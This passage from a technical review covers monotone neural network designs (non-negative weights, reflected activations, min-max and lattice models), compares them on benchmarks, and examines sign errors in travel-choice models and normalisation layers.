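Only the first layer has to distinguish between inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana label each input 1, −1 or 0. They replace that input's first-layer weights with their absolute values if the label is 1, with minus their absolute values if it is −1, and leave them unchanged if it is 0. All later layers have non-negative weights. In a model of train travel, service frequency might have the label 1, the fare −1 and the time of day 0. Every path from the fare to the output then has exactly one negative weight, in the first layer, so every term in the chain rule is zero or negative. The paths from the time of day can have either sign.

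This treatment of free inputs is simple but restrictive, because they still pass through layers with non-negative weights. Runje and Shankaranarayana also describe a version in which the free inputs first go through an ordinary network of their own, whose outputs then join the constrained part as additional free inputs. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, goes a step further. Writing x_c for the constrained inputs and x_u for the free ones, a unit in that design computes

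w·x + Ψ(x_u)·x_c + v·Φ(x_u) − b,

where Φ is any network and Ψ is a network with non-negative outputs. The constrained entries of w are also non-negative, while v can have any sign. The free inputs can thus change how strongly a constrained input acts on the unit, but never the direction in which it acts. For example, the time of day could determine how sharply demand falls with the fare.

### With relu, the network is always convex

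A function of one variable is convex if its slope never decreases. More generally, a function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Relu is convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying relu to a convex function. A relu network with non-negative weights is therefore convex, however many layers and units it has.

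Taking absolute values of the weights in the earlier example network, f(x) = relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5), gives relu(x) + 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5), which has slopes of 1, 4 and 7. This removes the dip, but each new unit can now only make the curve steeper. The constraint therefore also excludes the monotone alternative, g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 2), because it levels off at 0.5. The function 0.5 + relu(x − 2) would fit the example's three data points just as well, because they happen to lie on a convex curve.

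Many monotone relationships are not convex. The number of passengers on a bus rises with demand until the bus is full, and then stays the same. Measured in busloads, it is min(x, 1), where x is the demand. Suppose a convex function g stays within e of this curve on [0, 2]. Then g(0) ≤ e and g(2) ≤ 1 + e, so by convexity g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2))/2 ≤ 0.5 + e. But the true value at x = 1 is 1, so g(1) must also be at least 1 − e, and therefore e is at least 0.25. The straight line 0.25 + 0.5x achieves this bound, with errors of 0.25 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A relu network with non-negative weights computes a convex function, so its maximum error can't be smaller than this line's, however many weights it has.

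The same reasoning gives a minimum error of 1/8 for √x on [0, 1], an example from Mikulincer and Reichman's *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022). Runje and Shankaranarayana show the effect by fitting a network to x³ on [−1, 1]. The function is concave for negative x and convex for positive x, and they found no significant improvement when they increased the number of hidden units from 2 to 32.

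The output is also convex in the free inputs if they enter the first layer directly. Their first-layer weights can have any sign, but the later layers still add up convex functions with non-negative weights. Such a network could represent demand that is high at both ends of the day and low in the middle, but not demand that peaks at noon. A separate network for the free inputs avoids this restriction. Classifiers are slightly less restricted because the sigmoid applied to their convex final score can produce a probability that is not convex.

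### Reflecting the activation

Runje and Shankaranarayana fix this by giving some units a reflected activation, −φ(−z). The reflection rotates the graph of φ by 180° about the origin, so an increasing function stays increasing but a convex one becomes concave. For relu, the reflected activation is −relu(−z), which rises until z = 0 and is flat after that. One such unit is enough for the bus example, because 1 − relu(1 − x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond it.

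One hidden layer that mixes the two types can fit x³, but it cannot fit an S-shaped curve. The combined slope of the relu units never decreases as the input grows, and that of the reflected units never increases. The network's slope at any point is therefore at most the sum of its slopes at the two ends of an interval around it. An S-curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so its middle slope exceeds this bound. Runje and Shankaranarayana add a third activation for such curves. When built from relu, this activation equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Each layer divides its units among the three activations in proportions that the modeller sets in advance.

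With these activations, the networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed and bounded region. The proof uses only the bounded activation, which behaves almost like a step when its input has a very large weight. Daniels and Velikova had shown in 2010 how to build any continuous monotone function of k inputs from steps, using non-negative weights and at most k hidden layers. In Runje and Shankaranarayana's experiments, however, networks that mostly used the unbounded activations trained more easily and gave better results. Their best networks also had far fewer layers than the proof allows.

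### How many layers monotone networks need

An ordinary network can approximate any continuous function with one hidden layer. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that this is no longer true with non-negative weights and step activations, where each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Four points are enough to show why:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 |
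| (0, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 |

These data are consistent with monotonicity, because (1, 1) is not below either (2, 0) or (0, 2). To raise the output between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the network needs units that switch on between those points. Such a unit has weights w₁ and w₂ whose sum reaches its threshold. If w₁ is the larger weight, then 2w₁ is at least w₁ + w₂, so the unit is also on at (2, 0). If w₂ is larger, it is on at (0, 2). Every unit that contributes to the rise at (1, 1) therefore also raises the output at one of the other two points, where it should stay at zero. (Mikulincer and Reichman use only the last three points. That works if the output layer has no bias. With a bias of −1, a network that adds one unit for x₁ ≥ 1 and another for x₂ ≥ 1 fits those three points, and including the origin rules it out.)

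They also proved that four layers, counting the output layer, are enough for any number of inputs. Such a network can fit any n data points that are consistent with monotonicity, using dn + 2n units for d inputs. It can also approximate any continuous monotone function to any chosen accuracy. It is an open question whether three layers would be enough.

The size of these networks is a bigger problem than their depth. For a function whose slope is at most L in any direction, Mikulincer and Reichman's construction uses (d + 2)(L√d / ε)ᵈ units to keep the error below ε. With four inputs, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 960,000 units. Other constructions may need far fewer for a particular function. But Mikulincer and Reichman also prove that there is a monotone function that an ordinary step network can approximate with a number of units that grows polynomially in d, while every step network with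 non-negative weights needs exponentially many to get its error below 1/2. The proof adapts a result about logic circuits, in which forbidding negation can make a monotone calculation exponentially longer. Like a circuit with negation, a network with mixed signs can reach a monotone result through intermediate steps that are not monotone.

Nobody has shown that credit scores or demand curves resemble this function, so the result is weak evidence about how large a practical network has to be. It does show that the weight constraint can require a larger network, even though constrained networks can approximate every monotone function.

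### Alternating the flat sides

Step activations are useful in proofs, but gradient descent can't train them because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Sartor and colleagues extend the four-layer result to trainable activations. ReLU is flat on the left and its reflection is flat on the right, so using them in successive layers gives an approximate step without any bounded activation. For example, relu(1 − relu(−αx)) is 0 up to x = −1/α and 1 from x = 0 onwards, and a larger α makes it steeper.

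Their theorem covers any non-decreasing activations that level off on alternating sides. With three hidden layers and non-negative weights, such a network can match a monotone function at any finite set of points. For relu, reflected relu and relu again, and with points x₁, …, xₙ sorted from the lowest target value to the highest, the construction is as follows:

1. For every pair of points, some coordinate of the later point is larger than that of the earlier one, since otherwise monotonicity would not allow it a higher target. A unit in the first layer can therefore be zero at the earlier point and positive at the later one.
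2. In the second layer, unit i combines the first-layer units that compare xᵢ with each later point. It is nonzero only where all of those are zero, which is true at xᵢ and false at every later point.
3. In the third layer, unit i is on only where the second-layer units for all the earlier points are zero. That makes it on at xᵢ and every later point, and off at every earlier one.
4. The output layer gives each third-layer unit a weight equal to the increase from the previous target value to its own. At xᵢ these increases add up to exactly the right value.

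A monotone network that matches a continuous monotone function on a fine enough grid also approximates it everywhere, because the network's values between grid points stay within the range of its values at the surrounding grid points. The theorem therefore gives universal approximation and explains why Runje and Shankaranarayana's shallow networks did well. It also suggests that their bounded activation may be unnecessary. It does not show that training will find a good network. The construction needs extremely large weights and a separate unit for each pair of points, which a trained network is unlikely to have.

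A surprising corollary is that four layers of non-positive weights with ordinary relu can approximate any monotone function, whereas non-negative weights with relu can't even approximate min(x, 1). Two successive layers of non-positive weights preserve the direction of the response because their minus signs cancel. With relu between them, they are equivalent to non-negative weights with a reflected relu. The formula for the bus, 1 − relu(1 − x), is an example, with a weight of −1 in both layers.

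Such a network can still be impossible to train. If all inputs are positive and the biases start at zero, every unit in the first layer receives a negative sum, relu turns it into zero, and no gradient gets through. Sartor and colleagues therefore remove the restriction on the weights and let each weight's sign select the activation. For an incoming value x, their layer computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

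where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight multiplies σ(x), which rises with x. A negative weight multiplies σ(−x), which falls with x, so their product rises again. The layer is monotone for any weights, and training can choose between relu and its reflection separately for each connection.

To see how this affects training, they measured the average gradient of the output with respect to the parameters in newly initialised networks 128 units wide, and averaged the results over 20 initialisations.

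| Monotone network | Average gradient with 4 layers | With 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, relu | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Sign of the weight selects the activation | 0.010 | 1.26 |

In an ordinary network, the positive and negative terms in each sum largely cancel out, but with non-negative weights and positive inputs there are no negative terms, so the sums grow with the width of the layer. Large sums push sigmoids onto their flat parts, where the gradient almost vanishes, while relu passes the growing values on to the next layer. Relu capped at 6 did worst in this test, with gradients of exactly zero. Sartor and colleagues' layer avoids both extremes, though its gradient also grows more than a hundredfold between 4 and 10 layers. When fitted to cos x + x, which rises but repeatedly levels off, it learned faster than the sigmoid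 network.

They leave open whether activations that never become flat, such as leaky ReLU, could also work. Another drawback of bounded activations is that a network built entirely from them has a bounded output, so it must eventually level off even where the true relationship keeps rising.

### Minimums of maximums

Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, had avoided the convexity problem in 1997 with a different design. The network computes several linear functions of the inputs, all with positive weights, and divides them into groups. It takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum across the groups:

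f(x) = min over groups k of [ max over j of (w₍ₖ,ⱼ₎·x − t₍ₖ,ⱼ₎) ].

The maximum or minimum of increasing functions is also increasing, so the result is monotone. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and taking the minimum across groups lets the function be concave in places. The bus example needs only two groups, one containing x and the other the constant 1. Sill uses an exponential to keep the weights positive, so the trained network can get very close to the constant but can't match it exactly.

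This design can also approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. Sill's proof places a grid over the input region and creates one group for each grid point p. The group contains a constant equal to the target's value at p and, for each input, a very steep function that exceeds the constant once that input passes p's coordinate. If some input of x is at least one grid step past p's coordinate, p's group gives a very high value and cannot be the minimum. The remaining groups give at least the target's value at the grid point just below x, and the group for the point just above x gives exactly the target's value at that point. The network's output and the target's value at x therefore both lie between these two values, which get closer together as the grid gets finer.

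In practice the networks train badly. At any given input, a single linear function determines the output, so only that function receives a gradient. Training never directly changes a function that isn't selected at any training point, so it tends to remain unused. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Monotonic Networks*, counted how many functions were in use after training. Each network had six groups of six functions and had to learn x², √x or an S-shaped curve from 100 noisy points. Over 63 runs, the median number in use was 3 out of 36, and the maximum was 5. In seven runs only one function was in use, so the network fitted a straight line.

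Igel's remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

(1/β) ln(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₙ)),

and the minimum with the corresponding formula for −β. The result exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β. For groups of six, that is 1.8 at β = 1 and 0.018 at β = 100. Training adjusts β along with the weights. Because the error can be as small as desired, the smooth network can approximate everything that Sill's can.

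*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) explains that the slope of the smooth maximum is a weighted average of the slopes of all its functions. The weights are all positive, so every function receives some gradient, although a function far below the maximum receives very little when β is large. In Igel's experiments, the smooth network had the lowest median test error on all three curves, ahead of Sill's original network, monotone decision trees and a lattice model.

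Smoothing makes the network harder to invert. With true maximums and minimums and a single constrained input, an exact formula gives the input at which the output reaches a chosen level. The formula finds the input at which each linear function reaches that level, takes the smallest of these inputs within each group, and then takes the largest of the results across the groups. The smooth version has no such formula, so *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* searches for the input numerically.

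Sill's design is still in use. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds a small monotone network between each maximum and the final minimum. To prove universal approximation, it sets these networks to leave their input unchanged, which essentially reduces the model to Sill's.

### Integrating a positive function

In *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019), Wehenkel and Louppe let a network represent the slope, keep it positive and then integrate it. For one constrained input x and free inputs u,

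f(x, u) = c(u) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, u) dt,

where g is a network with a positive output and c is any network. The slope of f in x is g(x, u), so it always has the right sign. Inside g the weights can have any sign, and any activation will do, including SiLU. Only its final output has to be positive, and an exponential takes care of that.

The integral usually has no formula, so the computer has to approximate it by evaluating g at several points, which makes every prediction slower. The approximation can also fail to be monotone. For example, if g(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the exact integral from 0 to x is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which always rises. The crudest approximation, the length of the interval times the value of g at its midpoint, is x·e^(−x/2), which falls once x is greater than 2. Using more points makes such errors smaller and moves them to larger x, but doesn't rule them out if the points move with x. An integral over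 one input fixes the sign of the slope in that input alone, so the usual way to constrain several inputs is to add up several such functions or apply them one after another.

### Lattices

A lattice is a lookup table that fills in the values between its entries by interpolation. The smallest useful one has two inputs between 0 and 1 and stores a value for each corner of the square: a₀₀, a₁₀, a₀₁ and a₁₁, where the first index refers to x₁ and the second to x₂. The output at any other point is a weighted average of the four. Its slope in x₁ is

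(1 − x₂)(a₁₀ − a₀₀) + x₂(a₁₁ − a₀₁).

This is a weighted average of the differences along two opposite edges of the square. It is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a₁₀ ≥ a₀₀ and a₁₁ ≥ a₀₁. For example, if a₀₀ = 0, a₁₀ = 0.6, a₀₁ = 0.5 and a₁₁ = 1, the slope in x₁ goes from 0.6 along the lower edge to 0.5 along the upper edge. Unlike the rule about non-negative weights, this condition is also necessary, so it doesn't exclude any monotone function the table could represent. Larger tables need one such inequality for each pair of neighbouring entries.

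The inequalities restrict the table's values during training. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2016) introduced monotone tables of this kind, and *Deep Lattice Networks* (2017) stacked them in layers. Both methods also pass inputs through one-dimensional monotone curves, called calibrators. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have deployed these methods in ranking systems.

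The main limitation is the size of the table, which has Lᵈ entries for d inputs with L values each. Even with two values per input, 20 inputs need about a million entries. Large problems therefore need many small tables, each covering a few inputs. A later design, the hierarchical lattice layer, needs fewer entries because d includes only the constrained inputs. It can be trained by ordinary gradient descent without explicit inequality constraints.

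### How the architectures compare

The most recent broad comparison, which Krasnov and colleagues published in June 2026, includes two approaches not described above. One is the Lipschitz-bounded network, which limits how steeply an unconstrained network can fall and then adds a linear term large enough to offset the fall. The other is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection. The comparison includes two of these, and one is Krasnov and colleagues' own.

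The data sets cover reoffending (COMPAS, 4 of 13 inputs constrained), loan defaults (5 of 28), heart disease (2 of 13), comments on blog posts (8 of about 280) and the fuel economy of cars (Auto MPG, 3 of 7). The first three columns give accuracy on test data in per cent. The last two give the root mean squared error for blogs and the mean squared error for cars. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

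| Architecture | COMPAS | Loans | Heart disease | Blogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of lattices | 66.3 ± 0.1 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | – | 0.164 ± 0.002 | – |
| Non-negative weights, three activations | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 65.3 ± 0.01 | 89 ± 0 | 0.156 ± 0.001 | 8.37 ± 0.08 |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 65.44 ± 0.03 | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 7.58 ± 1.2 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 65.41 ± 0.03 | 88.5 ± 1.0 | 0.192 ± 0.002 | 7.51 ± 1.6 |
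| Earlier Kolmogorov–Arnold (MonoKAN) | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.0 | 0.155 ± 0.0 | 6.2 ± 0.02 |
| Krasnov and colleagues' Kolmogorov–Arnold (MKAN) | 69.6 ± 0.00 | 65.49 ± 0.00 | 89.6 ± 0.02 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 6.7 ± 4.2 |

Apart from the lattices, the architectures are within 0.6 percentage points of each other on COMPAS and 0.2 on loans. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one over another, especially because many of the rows come from earlier papers with different procedures. Runje and Shankaranarayana, for example, trained each tuned network ten times and reported the mean and spread of the best five runs, which raises the mean and shrinks the spread. Krasnov and colleagues warn that the tiny spreads for the two Kolmogorov–Arnold networks reflect a small number of runs. On the car data, the spread of 4.2 for their own network is larger than the difference between any two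 architectures.

Implementation can matter more than architecture. A plain network with non-negative weights scored 67.3% on COMPAS in Runje and Shankaranarayana's comparison, but a sigmoid version scored 69.3% in Sartor and colleagues'. The smooth min-max network has the worst blog result in the table, yet a smaller version of it reached 0.154, matching the best. Sartor and colleagues' own network isn't in the table, but they report 69.5% on COMPAS, 0.149 on blogs and 94% on heart disease. Those results would put it first or close to first, though they also come from a separate set of experiments. The original min-max network does clearly worse in their comparison, with 75% on heart disease and an error of 10.1 on cars, as expected given its silent units.

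Igel points out a more basic weakness of these benchmarks. Most of the inputs are unconstrained, so the results may depend mainly on how each model handles those inputs. Krasnov and colleagues also tested the models on random polynomials with positive coefficients, where every input is constrained. With six inputs, the median squared error over 21 splits of the data was 0.02 for the smooth min-max network, 0.05 for MKAN and 0.10 for the hierarchical lattice. The differences between architectures are much larger here than on the real data, and the simplest of the three models has the lowest error.

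## Relying on architecture and normalisation instead of a constraint

Some modellers impose no sign. They choose a network structure and data scaling that tend to produce sensible responses, train on the ordinary loss, and then inspect the slopes. Their main argument is that a downward slope in the fare is no evidence about travellers if the constraint forced it. When an unconstrained network learns that slope, the data are at least consistent with the theory. A slope with the wrong sign is then a reason to look for a missing variable, as Kennedy recommends for regressions, though occasionally it is a real exception, like the demand for rice in Hunan.

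Relying on architecture and normalisation works only if the structure rules out most wrong signs and inspection finds the rest. A modeller who keeps changing the structure until the signs look right is also imposing them, but less openly than with a constraint.

Much of the evidence comes from travel-choice models, because papers on these models routinely report elasticities. The elasticity of an option's probability with respect to an attribute is the percentage change in the probability when the attribute rises by 1%. Travel times and costs are positive, so an elasticity has the same sign as the corresponding input gradient.

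### A separate network for each option

In a fully connected network, the score of every option depends on the attributes of every other option, so a higher train fare can move the score for driving in either direction. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: Architectural Design with Alternative-Specific Utility Functions*, removed these connections. Their ASU-DNN gives each option i its own network, which computes a utility Vᵢ from that option's attributes and the traveller's characteristics. The logit formula then turns the utilities into probabilities. If c is the cost of option i, the slopes are

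∂Pᵢ/∂c = Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) · ∂Vᵢ/∂c for option i itself, and

∂Pⱼ/∂c = −PᵢPⱼ · ∂Vᵢ/∂c for any other option j.

Both contain the same factor, ∂Vᵢ/∂c, which is why six penalties were enough for Haj-Yahia and colleagues' network with separate utilities.

This simplicity restricts how people switch between options. Dividing the second slope by Pⱼ shows that all the other options have the same elasticity. If the train fare rises, passengers therefore move to the bus and the car in proportion to their existing shares, even if the bus is the closer substitute. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

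Nothing in the structure makes ∂Vᵢ/∂c negative. In *Alternative Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ASU-DNN on trips in London by car, public transport, bicycle and foot, and computed elasticities on about 16,000 test trips. The average elasticity with respect to driving cost was −0.02 for driving and −0.12 for each of the other modes. By the two formulas, these elasticities must have opposite signs for any single trip, so both averages can be negative only if the slope is negative for some trips and positive for others. An analyst who looked only at the average for driving would have seen the expected sign.

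*An economically-consistent discrete choice model with flexible utility specification* (2024) adds shared weights to the separate ones, so that a euro counts the same whichever option it is spent on. This removes an inconsistency between options, but the effect of cost can still have the wrong sign for all of them.

### Keeping part of the utility linear

TasteNet leaves the utility linear in the attributes and uses a network only for the coefficients:

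Vᵢ = Σₖ βₖ(z) · xᵢₖ,

where z holds the traveller's characteristics. The slope of the utility in cost is β_cost(z). It can differ between a student and a pensioner, but for any one person it is the same at every fare. This rules out a utility that falls with the fare over one range and rises over another. It also rules out genuine curvature, unless the modeller first transforms the attribute, for example by taking its logarithm. The network can still produce a positive cost coefficient for some people. Ending it with minus an exponential would prevent this, and would make TasteNet a hard-constrained network, though it can also learn the right signs without that.

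L-MNL splits the utility into a linear part and a network part, Vᵢ = β·xᵢ + rᵢ(qᵢ). If cost appears only in x, its slope is a single number, as in an ordinary logit. That number can have the wrong sign, but the error is easy to see. If cost also enters q, the slope becomes β_cost + ∂rᵢ/∂c, and the coefficient alone no longer determines it. If q instead contains a variable that is only correlated with cost, the coefficient is still the slope, but its value depends on how training happened to divide the shared effect between the two parts. *DeepLogit* (Oon, Mepparambath and Feng, 2025) reports that the developers of L-MNL found that the variables in the two parts should be uncorrelated if the coefficients are to keep their meaning.

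### Letting the options affect each other

Zhou and colleagues wanted to relax the proportional switching of ASU-DNN without returning to a fully connected network. In their models, each option is a node in a graph, and an edge lets one option's attributes affect another's utility. The most structured version groups car with public transport and cycling with walking. In this version, an option's utility is the sum of its own term, φᵢ, and a term A shared with the other option in its group. The less structured versions connect all four options, either with equal weights or with attention weights, which the network computes separately for each trip.

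The next table compares the models on the London data. Each of the last two columns gives the share of test trips for which the utility of one mode falls with both its own time and its own cost.

| Model | Accuracy | Car: right signs | Public transport: right signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 71.3% | 100% | 100% |
| TasteNet | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ResLogit (logit plus correction layers) | 72.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
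| ASU-DNN | 73.1% | 13.8% | 78.8% |
| Graph, two groups | 73.1% | 14.6% | 87.0% |
| Graph, all connected | 73.0% | 24.2% | 83.2% |
| Graph, attention weights | 73.1% | 34.3% | 82.0% |

The flexible models predict about one percentage point better than TasteNet, but for most trips their utility of driving rises with time or cost. Cost probably accounts for most of these wrong signs, because the average elasticities of driving with respect to driving time are all close to −1. Longer drives cost more, and people are more likely to drive on longer trips, so the estimated effect of cost may include some of the effect of distance.

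A slope with the right sign can still be useless. Among the trips that passed the check, the attention model estimated the average value of an hour's driving time at £1,065, compared with £40 in the logit. Such estimates become very large when the cost slope, their denominator, is nearly zero.

The worst average error in the two-group model is for cycling. A 1% longer ride raised the predicted probability of cycling by 0.40% and of walking by 0.09%. The shared term A affects both modes equally, so subtracting one elasticity from the other cancels it and leaves 0.31, which is the ride time multiplied by the slope of cycling's own term. That slope therefore had the wrong sign on average, so the shared term isn't the only problem. Cyclists made only 3% of the trips, which leaves little evidence about what deters them.

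The same model also predicted less cycling when the walk got longer, with an elasticity of −2.43. ASU-DNN's simpler structure rules out this error on any trip where the model correctly predicts that a longer walk makes walking less likely. Walking and cycling times both grow with distance, so the data rarely show one changing without the other.

The results are better where the effect is strong and the data are plentiful. In a second data set, from Chicago, the models had travel times but no costs, and every model gave each mode a negative average elasticity with respect to its own travel time. The gain in accuracy was also larger there, with ASU-DNN at 75.6% and TasteNet at 70.9%. This is the best case for letting models learn signs without a constraint, but the unrestricted graphs still showed some wrong effects across modes, such as a longer journey by public transport making walking less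 likely.

Zhou and colleagues describe the patterns of their most flexible models as reasonable overall, based partly on curves that vary the driving time for an average traveller. Those curves slope the right way, but they cover only one attribute and one profile, and the shares in the table show how much they leave out. The paper acknowledges that the graph models do not guarantee monotonicity and suggests adding constraints.

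### Fixed coefficients inside a flexible model

DeepLogit takes the linear coefficients from a logit and freezes them before adding a flexible part. Oon and colleagues applied it to route choice on public transport in Singapore, using smart-card records from one weekday in February 2018. The four attributes of each route are time in the vehicle, fare, walking time between services, and number of transfers. A further 93 features describe the type of fare card and the land use around the stops. The flexible part is either a set of squares and products of the features or a transformer, a network that combines the features using attention.

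| Model | Fare coefficient | Accuracy on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | −1 (fixed) | 75.2% |
| Quadratic, 4 features, free coefficients | 0.68 | 77.5% |
| Quadratic, 97 features, free coefficients | 0.28 | 78.7% |
| Quadratic, 97 features, frozen coefficients | −1 (fixed) | 77.8% |
| Transformer, free coefficients | −0.09 | 83.6% |
| Transformer, frozen coefficients | −1 (fixed) | 82.9% |

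Oon and colleagues present the positive fare coefficients as a sign that the unconstrained models are no longer interpretable, but the coefficient is not the slope in these models. If a utility contains βx + γx², its slope is β + 2γx, which can have the opposite sign to β. Oon and colleagues also fixed the fare coefficient at −1 in the first, linear model, so its sign is an assumption carried into the later models, not a finding from the data.

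The elasticities are more informative. Oon and colleagues computed them for 1,000 pairs of origins and destinations where the traveller had not taken the fastest route, and found three kinds of wrong sign:

- On trips of under 40 minutes, more time in the vehicle made a route more attractive in the quadratic model with free coefficients. The same happened in a version that kept the four attributes separate from the other features without freezing all their coefficients.
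- Just above the minimum fare, a higher fare made a route more attractive in the free transformer, even though its fare coefficient is negative.
- Below 15 minutes, more walking made a route more attractive in four of the models, including the quadratic one with frozen coefficients.

The last result occurred even though that model's walking coefficient is frozen at −2.89. The squares and products of the four attributes seem to have stayed in the flexible part, where they could outweigh the frozen coefficient. This would explain the model's reported size of 4,478 parameters, which is exactly the sum of 93 linear terms and 4,371 squares and products for 93 features, plus 4 linear terms and 10 squares and products for the four attributes.

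In the constrained transformer, the four attributes bypass the flexible part and enter only the final sum, so the utility's slope in each attribute has the sign of that attribute's frozen coefficient. Freezing the coefficient would not guarantee this sign if the attribute could also affect the output another way. Accuracy is only 0.7 percentage points lower than with free coefficients.

Oon and colleagues also offer behavioural explanations for the wrong signs. Singapore's fare system allows up to 45 minutes for a transfer, and some passengers may take slower routes to run errands on the way. Others may walk further to take a train instead of a bus. If so, the positive slope for walking reflects a preference for rail rather than for walking, and adding a variable for rail would correct it. A constraint would have hidden this evidence of a missing variable. These explanations are plausible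 but untested, and they are hard to judge from this sample because it contains only trips on which people had already passed up the fastest route.

### Fewer layers

With the same number of units, a shallower network's output generally has fewer places to change direction. If the network has one input and one hidden layer of n relu units, its output has at most n creases and so at most n + 1 straight pieces. Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. The function t(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output back into the same function gives two such peaks, and each further repetition doubles their number. Ten layers of two units each produce 1,024 pieces over that interval, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

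Trained networks rarely look like this, but the calculation explains why a deep network can hide narrow dips that a shallow one cannot. A shallow network can still fail to be monotonic. The earlier example, relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5), has one hidden layer with three units and falls between x = 1 and x = 1.5.

### Scaling the inputs

Modellers usually standardise each input before training, replacing x with z = (x − m)/s, where m is its mean and s its standard deviation in the training data. Since s is positive, this never changes the sign of a slope. It does change the size:

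∂f/∂z = s · ∂f/∂x.

A gradient penalty computed on the standardised inputs therefore gives each input a different weight. In the London data, the standard deviation is 18.6 minutes for the time on public transport and £3.49 for the cost of driving. Suppose a network has wrong slopes of 0.01 per minute for time and 0.01 per pound for cost. In standardised units the slopes are 0.186 and 0.035, so a linear penalty weights the time error five times as heavily as the cost error, and a squared penalty 28 times.

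Another common method divides by the range instead of the standard deviation, which makes the result depend on the most extreme observations. Walking times in the Chicago data have a standard deviation of 152 minutes but a range of 1,479 minutes. Changing from one scaling to the other would multiply the slope by almost ten without changing the model's predictions. A margin ε has the same problem. Modellers who change the scaling should either retune the penalty weight or convert the slopes back to minutes and pounds first.

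### Batch normalisation

Normalisation layers apply a similar rescaling inside the network. Their purpose is to stabilise and speed up training, not to control signs. Batch normalisation takes the value u that reaches a unit and computes

γ · (u − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here γ and β are trainable, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that unit's values over the current batch of examples. After training, both are fixed, so the layer multiplies u by a constant with the same sign as γ and then adds another constant.

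A negative γ hardly matters in an unconstrained network, where it is no different from a negative weight. But it can reverse the response in a network with non-negative weights, so *Learning to Bound* leaves the scale out. The same problem arises in convex networks, which also need non-negative weights after the first layer. *Uniformly convex neural networks and non-stationary iterated network Tikhonov (iNETT) method* (Bianchi, Lai and Li, 2022) requires every γ to be non-negative. Its convexity result applies only to the trained network, because the mean and variance change with the inputs during training.

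That dependence can also make a gradient penalty inaccurate. Software often computes input gradients by summing the outputs over the batch and differentiating the sum. With batch normalisation in training mode, changing one example's input also changes the outputs for all the others. If only a linear output layer follows the normalisation, the sum is constant because the normalised values always add up to zero across the batch, so every computed gradient is zero whatever the true slope. With relu layers in between, the computed gradient is usually not zero, but it still mixes the effects on different examples. Computing the penalty with the fixed statistics used after training avoids this.

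### Layer normalisation can reverse a sign

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) replaces batch statistics with layer statistics. For each example, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all the units in the layer, changes each unit's value aᵢ to yᵢ = (aᵢ − μ)/σ, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. The calculation is the same during and after training, so the units still affect each other in the finished network.

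Suppose one unit's value, aⱼ, rises slightly in a layer of d units. The mean rises by 1/d of the increase, which lowers every other normalised value. The standard deviation changes by yⱼ/d times the increase, which moves the other values towards zero or away from it. Together, for any other unit i,

∂yᵢ/∂aⱼ = −(1 + yᵢyⱼ)/(dσ).

Ignoring the trainable scale and the small constant ε, the derivative of one unit's normalised value with respect to another unit's input is negative unless the two units are on opposite sides of the mean and far enough from it that the product of their normalised values, yᵢyⱼ, is below −1. Raising one unit therefore usually lowers the others. This follows from the full matrix of derivatives in Than (2025), *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*.

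Three units with values 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so their normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third value rises to 5, the mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation 2.16, and the normalised values become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. The middle unit's normalised value falls although its original value did not change. The first unit's normalised value rises because the product of its normalised value and the third's was −1.5.

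If the output is 0.1y₁ + y₂ + 0.1y₃, it falls from 0 to −0.42 even though all the weights are positive. With three equal weights the output would not change, because the normalised values always add to zero. The proof that non-negative weights make a network monotone relies on every layer preserving order, which layer normalisation does not do.

RMS normalisation, which many language models use, divides each value by the root mean square of the layer without subtracting the mean. Leaving out the subtraction doesn't help. In the example, the middle value falls from 0.77 to 0.34.

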